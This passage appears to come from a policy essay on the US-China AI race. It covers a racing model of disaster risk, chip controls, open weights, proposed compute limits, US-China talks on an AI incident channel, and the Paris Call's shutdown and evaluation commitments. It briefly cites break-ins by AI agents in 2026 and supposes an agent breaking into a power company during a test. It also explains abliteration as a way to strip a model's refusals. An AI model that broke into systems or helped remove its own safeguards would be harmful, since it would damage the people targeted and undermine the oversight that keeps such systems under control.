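Chip controls should widen the American lead, which makes the leader safer in the model, but they may also increase enmity. Suppose they raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.8. The leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.5, and the risk of disaster would rise from 40% to 50%. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the example shows only that greater enmity can outweigh the safety gained from a larger lead.

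Open weights narrow the lead and add teams, because followers can start from a strong model. They also let everyone see how capable the publisher is. All three effects tend to raise the risk when the teams are hostile. But if a winner published its model, the others would be less badly off for losing, and this would lower enmity.

The answer also depends on whether the teams are countries or companies. The leading country is months ahead of the next, but the leading company's nearest rival is usually another American company and may be only weeks behind, as OpenAI was when xAI released Grok 4. Chip controls on China do nothing about competition between American companies, and American safety rules that applied to all of them would do much more.

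Several of the model's assumptions fail in reality:

- **One finish.** Developers release one model after another, and no release so far has ended the competition.
- **Safety always costs speed.** Customers don't want a coding agent that deletes their files, so some safety work helps a developer sell its product. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* made a similar objection, that teams may need some safety for their AI to be effective at all.
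- **A disaster ends everything.** The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 did limited damage and led the White House to ask for auditors. The model has no warnings of this kind and no government that could act on them.
- **Teams know the risk.** Each team knows exactly how likely its choices are to cause a disaster. Real developers disagree widely about this, and an overconfident one would take more risk than the model predicts.

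Most of these failures make the model too pessimistic, but the last could make it too optimistic. The model is useful for working out how a policy might change incentives, but its percentages are not forecasts.

### A larger lead, a limit or wider use

Amodei and other supporters of a larger American lead see it as time that the leader can spend on safety. The racing model supports this view only if the leader does spend the time that way, and a government that refuses to slow down at all gains no safety from its lead. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

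A very large lead might also provoke an attack. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it expected the project to give the rival lasting dominance. They compare the resulting stand-off with nuclear deterrence. The comparison is imperfect because a missile launch is easy to recognise, while a training run that is about to produce a decisive model may look like any other.

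Others want a negotiated limit. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. If the United States and China both accepted such a limit, neither would have to fear that the other was using the pause to catch up.

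A limit on training compute would be difficult to verify. Frontier training needs tens of thousands of chips from a few manufacturers, and satellites can detect the cooling equipment of a large data centre. But inspectors would find it much harder to tell whether a permitted data centre was serving customers or training a forbidden model. The limit would also need to be lowered every year, smuggled chips make it uncertain how many each side has, and published model weights give a cheater a better starting point. Despite these serious problems, a limit that catches only the largest training runs could slow both sides down.

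People who emphasise diffusion doubt that either side needs to win. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gained most from earlier industrial revolutions by using new technology widely. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in some of the most advanced sciences, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers and spread machine tools through many industries. If AI follows this pattern, training workers and improving electricity grids will matter more than a seven-month lead.

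However, the historical pattern may not hold if AI can do the research for its next generation, which machine tools could not do. Whether or not it holds, supporters of a limit can be right if one badly controlled system could do enough damage.

### What Washington and Beijing have told each other

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Contacts under Trump took longer to develop. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

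On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. The two sides kept chip controls out of these talks (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). After a three-day summit in Washington later that week, both governments said they would establish a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

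A warning channel between the US and China could be useful if, for example, an AI agent from a Chinese company broke into an American power company during a test. A quick warning from Beijing would help American officials recognise an accident before they responded to it as an attack. But they would have to believe the warning, and a real attacker could claim to have had an accident. Experts interviewed for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) see room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management but expect mistrust to limit it. Some Chinese commentators took the talks as a sign that Washington feared losing, according to Asia Times (2026).

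Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. The exchange could reveal something about each side's capabilities. In the racing model, the risk from two moderately hostile teams falls from 56% to 42% if each knows the other's capability as well as its own. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the planned dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. Six days after the speech, BIS released its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies.

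Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for more cooperation, alongside energy and farm products. The disputes over chips remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Ng expected the two leaders to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

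The next day Bessent said more specifically that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but "involved" could mean very little. For example, an officer with five seconds to approve each target on a computer's list is involved, although the computer has made most of the decision. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention a military agreement.

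Trump had also told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would not let anyone "control and stifle" the technology. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "robust regulation", while Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) translates the phrase into Turkish as "globalist regulation". Opposition to globalist regulation would leave room for strict American rules, but either version makes an international limit on AI development unlikely for now.

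### France, Canada and the Paris Call

France and Canada have little chance of winning a race to the most powerful AI, but they would suffer if the winner caused a disaster. They therefore have a strong interest in safety rules for American and Chinese developers, even as they fund their own. On 9 November 2026, Macron brought together about 50 government leaders, developers and researchers, in Paris and online. He said the participants supported independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents and accountability for developers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026).

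The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories, including those of France, Canada, Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. The list does not include the United States, China, Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. China had signed the declaration at Macron's previous AI summit, in February 2025, but the United States and Britain had refused to.

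The developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them much discretion. They also commit to building ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This could matter a lot for the leading companies, whose most capable systems may spend months in internal use before release.

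The shutdown promise has much less effect on open-weight models, which the Call covers separately. Developers "acknowledge the risk" of people removing safeguards, including through abliteration, a technique that finds the internal pattern behind a model's refusals and deletes it from the weights. They also stress the importance of preserving the benefits of open weights. Mistral and Cohere could agree to this without changing how they publish their models.

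The French safety group CeSIA says the Paris Call has no means of making companies comply, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The Call contains no deadlines or penalties, while the White House Accord sets dates for hiring auditors. The Call is broader, though, and covers whistleblowers and the sharing of test results between countries. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both documents, and no Chinese developer signed either.
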